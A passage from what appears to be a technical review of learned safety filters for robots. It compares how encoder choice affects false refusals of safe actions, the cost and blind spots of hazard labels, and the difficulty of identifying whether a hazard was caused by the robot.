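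In one of the reference results, the same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the true state, including the position of the block, compared with 16.1% when given the safety encoder's latent state. No latent state can contain more information than the true state, so the safety encoder had evidently also arranged the information in a form that a small classifier could use more easily. The scene pairs show that the safety encoder outperformed the other encoders partly because their latent states lacked the block, and the form of its information may also have contributed.

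The advantage also depends on how strict the filter has to be. When the filters were allowed to accept only 0.2% of hazards, the one using the planner's encoder refused 67% of safe actions and the one using the safety encoder refused 28%. When they were allowed to accept 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

### What labels cost and what they leave out

Labels were easy to obtain in the maze because the simulator could test the brakes after every action. On a real robot, testing whether a situation is recoverable means braking in it, and the robot may crash. Camera-based labels avoid that risk, but a person or a program has to judge the images. For the table-sweeping robot, Agrawal and colleagues needed 300 labelled recordings for the projector and 4,000 labelled images for calibration. Zhu and colleagues took object positions from the simulator, though an object detector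 could supply them for real images.

Labelling every tenth frame, as Cheng and colleagues did, cuts the number of queries to the vision-language model from 36,000 to 3,600 for an hour of driving at ten frames per second. At 3 seconds per query, labelling takes 3 hours instead of 30. But a danger that appears and disappears between two labelled frames gets no label, and any mistake the vision-language model makes is carried into the training data for the next nine frames.

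Labels cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. This is a particular weakness of the safety encoder, because nothing else in its training encourages it to retain information. If the labels concern walls and blocks, its 16 image features can omit a puddle or a warning light. Training with reconstruction puts at least some pressure on an encoder to represent a large unfamiliar object. It would therefore be unwise to replace the planner's encoder with a safety encoder. Mootz and colleagues run the two side by side, which also leaves the planner's predictions unchanged. A user of AnySafe can add a hazard after training by supplying an image, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model's training data included similar images.

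A hazard label also doesn't identify the cause. The label is "hazard" whether the cart hits the waiting robot or the robot drives into the cart's path. An example image of the collision has the same limitation, as does a vision-language model's judgment of whether a scene is dangerous.

The classifiers in the maze come closer to representing cause, because they receive the proposed action along with the latent state. An engineer could compare the score for the proposed action with the score for braking. But the maze cannot be used to test whether this comparison works for hazards with different causes. Only the ball moves, and braking from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, so with braking as the default, every hazard that starts from a recoverable state is agent-caused. The classifiers could therefore score perfectly even if the latent state had no information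 that separates the standing hit from the crossing.

To train on cause directly, an engineer would have to label each transition with both the outcome of the action taken and the outcome of the default. In a simulator, this takes one extra replay per transition, or 96,000 replays for the maze data. The second label would be unnecessary under the theorem's ideal conditions, because a latent state that correctly predicts failure after every sequence of actions already determines what would have happened under the default. The jointly trained encoder did not come close to meeting those conditions even for a stationary block, and a cart that starts to roll by chance violates them.
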